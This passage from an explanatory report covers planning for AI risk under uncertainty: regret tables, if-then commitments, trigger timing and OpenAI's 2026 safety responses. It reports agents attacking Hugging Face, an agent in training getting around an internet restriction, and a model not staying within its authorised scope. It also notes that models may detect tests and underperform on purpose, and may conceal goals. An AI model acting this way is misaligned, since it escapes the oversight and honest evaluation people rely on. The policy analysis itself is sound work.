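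| Ban | $50 billion | $400 billion | 12.5% | −$49.6 billion | −$10 billion |

She can adopt the reporting rule and reject the ban without learning more, because both decisions are the same across the whole range. Only the decision about the safeguard depends on a better estimate. Cheap measures therefore need less evidence, provided they would avert some of the loss, which a reporting rule would not do if nobody read the reports.

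If she has to decide about the safeguard now, under the rule she should use the average of the probabilities she considers possible. Suppose she thinks the true probability is between 0.1% and 10%, and spreads her uncertainty evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be below 1% as above. The average is then about 2.1%, and the safeguard is worth buying. If the range were ten times lower, from 0.01% to 1%, the average would be 0.21% and the safeguard would not be worth buying.

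The average depends heavily on the top of the range. If the planner keeps the bottom at 0.1% but raises the top to 100% because she refuses to rule out that disaster is certain, the average rises to 14.5%. That is enough to justify the ban, even though she has learned nothing new about the danger. Anyone who proposes an expensive restriction should therefore have to defend the highest probabilities in the range, which are the ones that people who doubt the danger will reject.

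A planner also needs less evidence to adopt a measure she can reverse. Suppose she thinks the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 0.015% or 1.5%, and a year of research will show which is right. The average is about 0.76%, so committing $2 billion to the safeguard today loses roughly $500 million on average. If she can instead spend $200 million in the first year and cancel the rest when the risk turns out to be low, she gains $400 million on average.

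Waiting until the research is finished would gain slightly more, $500 million, if the delay were harmless. But if starting a year late made the safeguard more than about 7% less effective, starting now would be better. If nobody does the research, the right to cancel is worth nothing, because the planner will know no more in a year than she does today.

A government can delay an open model's release for three months of testing and lift the delay if the tests find nothing, but nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. The government therefore needs much less evidence for the delay than for a permanent ban.

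## Planning for security without relying on one forecast

A planner who compares a measure's cost with the loss it would prevent still needs a probability, or at least a range that other people accept. When officials can't agree on one, they can look for plans that would work acceptably in several different futures. They can also decide in advance what evidence would lead them to change the plan.

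### Forecasts as material for scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to stop debating exact probabilities and to use forecasts to choose which scenarios to plan for. A scenario deserves a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would catch the government unprepared. Just as defence ministries plan for a war over Taiwan, an agency would keep a contingency plan for AGI arriving within a few years, whatever its staff believed about the date. The most helpful forecasts for such plans are conditional ones, such as estimates of how AI's abilities would develop under different investment or diplomatic choices.

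Sarma and colleagues also sort measures by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense mainly if it is far away. Officials who choose either should state the date they are assuming, so that others can tell when the assumption has failed.

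A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too late does more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues reply that this argument can justify almost any spending, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Premature rules also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and they discourage research, though nobody can count the studies that never happen. Sarma and colleagues instead prefer actions that are useful in every scenario. This settles the easy cases, but many of the strongest security measures are expensive and help in only some futures.

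Officials can agree on triggers for revisiting a plan. One trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself. They warn against responding to such signs automatically. Policy did not change dramatically when AI systems passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks, partly because people disagreed about what the results meant.

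A trigger also needs a test that can show when it has been reached. Two working weeks are 80 hours, far beyond what METR's task suite of early 2026 could measure, so METR could not have shown reliably that a model had passed this trigger. A trigger for reassessment also lets officials who dislike the answer reassess and then do nothing. This would be harder if the plan named who must decide and by what date, and required them to publish their reasons.

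### Testing a policy against five futures

The Government Office for Science designed *AI Scenarios 2030* for this kind of planning. More than 70 experts contributed to the original 2023 set, and the office rewrote the evidence for the 2026 edition. The scenarios' six uncertainties are how capable AI becomes, who has access to the best models, how secure AI systems are, how widely people use them, how many workers they displace, and how far countries cooperate. Each has a scale from 1 to 5 between plausible extremes for 2030. Even the lowest capability score describes systems much better than today's.

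A department tests a policy against each scenario and asks what that scenario would mean for its own area. For example, a policy might require AI companies to watch for users who want help with a cyberattack or a poison. It would probably work well in "Augmented Growth", where allied countries share safety standards that limit severe misuse. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, so attackers could run them on their own computers, where no company sees the requests. In "Take-Off", part of the danger comes from AI systems that conceal their goals, and a company that watched only its users would miss that danger.

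The department would learn that it needs other protections, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring of the AI systems. It would also learn that slow progress does not guarantee safety. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability, but "Slow Burn" scores 4 for security and "Open Frontier" only 2.

A policy that works in all five scenarios could still fail in another. Six uncertainties with two extremes each allow 64 combinations, though some are incoherent. The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume better AI leads to wider use, but high costs or legal barriers could keep use low. The scenarios also leave out anything the UK government does, so a department has to work out for itself how attackers and companies would respond to its policy.

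### Choosing the plan with the smallest regret

After comparing its options across several futures, a department can choose between them by minimising regret, which is the difference between a policy's cost in a given future and the cost of the best policy for that future. The table shows invented costs for three policies, with regrets in brackets. Each cost includes both the policy itself and the harm it fails to prevent.

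| Policy | Slow progress | Expected progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 100 (60) | 60 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 50 (10) | 10 |
| Restrict strictly | 60 (60) | 45 (25) | 40 (0) | 60 |

If progress is fast, waiting costs 100 and strict restriction costs 40, so the regret from waiting is 60. The largest regret from staged preparation is only 10, so a planner who follows this method would choose it without having to estimate how likely each future is.

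She still needs the nine costs, which are also conjectures. Suppose progress is fast and the safeguards arrive too late, so staged preparation fails and costs 100 instead of 50. Its largest regret rises to 60, and all three policies tie. Preparation remains the best choice at any cost below 100 in that future, so the estimate of 50 could be far too low without changing the result, unless preparation fails completely. The planner would therefore do better to ask specialists how the preparations might fail than to refine the other eight figures.

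The method also gives a far-fetched future as much weight as a likely one, so someone could change the result by adding an extreme scenario. Rough probabilities are a useful check on the result. If expected and fast progress are equally likely, waiting does better on average than preparation only when the chance of slow progress is above 78%. If slow and expected progress are equally likely, strict restriction does better than preparation only when the chance of fast progress is above 79%. That figure falls to 38% if preparation fails when progress is fast. People who disagree widely about dates can therefore agree to prepare, as long as they believe the preparations will work.

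### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or event is observed. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) explains how AI companies use such commitments. Painter, METR's policy director, has helped many companies write their policies. A company names the abilities it would not be ready to handle, tests its models for them, and lists the safeguards it would need. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, the company would need to ensure that the model refused such requests and that nobody could steal it and remove the refusals. A company without the safeguards would halt further development until it had them. Up to 20 companies have promised to publish such policies, under commitments first made at an international summit in Seoul.

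Painter argues that these policies let people agree on a response even if they disagree about when dangerous abilities will arrive. Someone who thinks they are far away has little reason to object, because the company needs no new safeguards until its tests find something. He has also seen companies hire security staff earlier as a result, because managers realise that missing safeguards could delay their next model. The policies can still be a burden for sceptics, though, and one small company thought it might have to move its whole team of 30 from research to security.

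The commitments assume that a precursor capability, meaning a weaker ability that can be measured, will appear early enough for the company to act. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the steps. Evaluators work out how future systems could cause harm, choose the precursors they expect to see, design tasks that measure them, and try to get current models to complete the tasks. If a model succeeds, the company stops until it has taken precautions.

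*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by the same two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the precursor so quickly that both appear between one round of tests and the next. A model may also acquire both at once, or reach the dangerous ability without the precursor. A breakthrough in training, or in how people use a model, could also cause a sudden jump in both.

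Evaluators can also miss abilities that a model already has. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A test therefore shows the least a model can do, and a model that detects a test might deliberately do badly.

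Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require companies to state and justify their assumptions, and to halt development if they can't. They think many of these assumptions cannot be justified today, so regulators who applied this rule strictly would have to stop work on the most advanced models now. Stopping makes sense if developers must prove safety first, as drug companies must, but the weakness of the tests is not enough to justify it, because failing to prove a model safe does not show that it is dangerous. A planner could accept their criticism of the tests and conclude only that she also needs safeguards that work without an early warning.

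### How early the warning has to come

Even a reliable precursor is useless if the safeguard takes longer to build than the danger takes to arrive. If an ability doubles every $d$ months and has reached a share $x$ of the dangerous level, the time left is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{1}{x}$$

For example, suppose officials would consider AI dangerous once it could carry out 40-hour cyberattacks, and the best system can now manage 10 hours. If that length doubles every four months, AI will reach the threshold in eight months, despite being only a quarter of the way there now. A safeguard that takes 12 months to build would be ready four months too late, even if work started today.

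To have the safeguard ready in time, officials must set the trigger at or below

$$x=2^{-(s+g)/d}$$

where $s$ is the number of months needed to build the safeguard and $g$ is the time between tests. The gap between tests matters because a system might pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. The table gives the trigger for a safeguard that takes 12 months.

| Doubling time | Time left at a quarter of the threshold | Trigger with continuous testing | Trigger with tests every six months |
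|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 35% | 21% |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 17% | 7% |
| 4 months | 8 months | 13% | 4% |
| 89 days | 5.9 months | 6% | 1% |

The top two rows use AISI's original and revised doubling times for cyber tasks. Someone who relied on the original figure would have expected the safeguard to be ready four months early, but at the revised pace it would have been more than two months late.

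When progress is fast, the trigger has to be so low that current models may have already passed it. The planner should then start building at once rather than wait for a sign. Triggers are better suited to measures that a company can take within days, such as limiting who may use a model. A company can also gain time by pausing development, although its competitors may continue.

### What developers did in 2026

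OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one of the best-known sets of commitments, faced its hardest test so far in August 2026. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that it rates "High" for a dangerous capability. For a model rated "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group recommends what is needed, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee.

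On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. The company said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

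OpenAI began releasing the model two days later but reserved its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also prevent some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The confirmed rating came only 25 days after the warning, so a company that waited for the warning before starting a year-long safeguard would have been much too late. OpenAI had begun tightening security earlier in Astra's development but had not finished. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026),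 many other tasks could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's new monitoring also added about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

The pauses gave OpenAI time that its early warning had not. A company can pause only if it is willing to fall behind. Six months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

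The argument for this change is reasonable, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. Painter describes an escape clause for similar situations, when a company believes that other systems already pose the danger and that stopping would make things worse. The company would continue, but would have to tell the authorities that the risk was intolerably high and call on the state to intervene. A condition based only on a company's lead is weaker, because when two companies are level, neither has to stop.

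OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version may well be stricter, but a planner cannot rely on a commitment that the company can change just as it begins to apply. A government that needs to guarantee a pause would have to put the trigger into law.

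### Whether the triggers came before the harm

OpenAI took all of its August measures after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The rule for Critical models had not applied, because the agents used an unreleased model other than Astra, which was the first that OpenAI rated Critical. Axios quotes the company's claim that later tests showed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If that is right, OpenAI already had suitable protection, but its commitments did not require using it where the attack began.

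| Event in 2026 | OpenAI's response | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attack Hugging Face in July | Pauses some training and isolates its tests better | After harm |
| OpenAI cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra in August | Pauses less secure work, then limits access to cyber tools | Before release |
| An agent in training gets around an internet restriction on 20 September | Halts training and testing of its most capable models | After the breach |
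| GPT-6.1 Astra does not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Shelves the release planned for October | Before release |

In these four cases, OpenAI acted before any harm occurred when the danger came from releasing a product, but after an incident when the danger came from its own research. The obvious remedy is to apply the triggers to training and testing too. Nobody can say how much harm the limits on Astra prevented, because nobody knows what people would have done with the full version.

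OpenAI has since made it easier to stop its models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the policy OpenAI published on 18 November, says the September halt lasted 11 days. It also describes a control system that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The system helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and OpenAI didn't notice the July attack until a week after it ended. OpenAI's policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also adds a review before each stage of a model's development and use.

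Outsiders are also starting to check the company's judgement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside OpenAI, with access to unreleased models and internal records. METR will examine how models behave and are monitored in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has not yet tested that number, but if even a fraction of the alleged incidents are confirmed, planners should not treat July's attack as an isolated event.

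### Matching the measure to the evidence

In established risk management, an organisation decides how much risk it will accept before it analyses the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that AI developers' safety practices often do not fit this process and may undermine it. A planner can follow the established process by writing down, before seeing any results, which measures each kind of evidence would justify.

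| Evidence | Measures it can support |
|---|---|
| A plausible scenario without measurements | Exercises, incident reporting and monitoring for early signs |
| A measured trend towards a dangerous ability | More frequent tests and an immediate start on slow safeguards |
| A precursor capability in a current model | Independent testing, tighter isolation and a deadline for the remaining safeguards |
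| The dangerous ability itself in a realistic test | Limits on access, a delayed release or a pause until the safeguards work |
| Actual harm or an escape from a test | A halt to the activity responsible, an outside investigation and binding rules |

No single row is enough to justify a long-lasting ban. Its supporters should also have to show that the possible harm is severe and that limits on access or a temporary pause would not be enough. Every pause should have a stated condition for ending it, such as safeguards that pass an independent test, because otherwise it may become a ban that nobody justified.

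Because nobody can recall an open model, a precursor capability may be enough to justify delaying its release.
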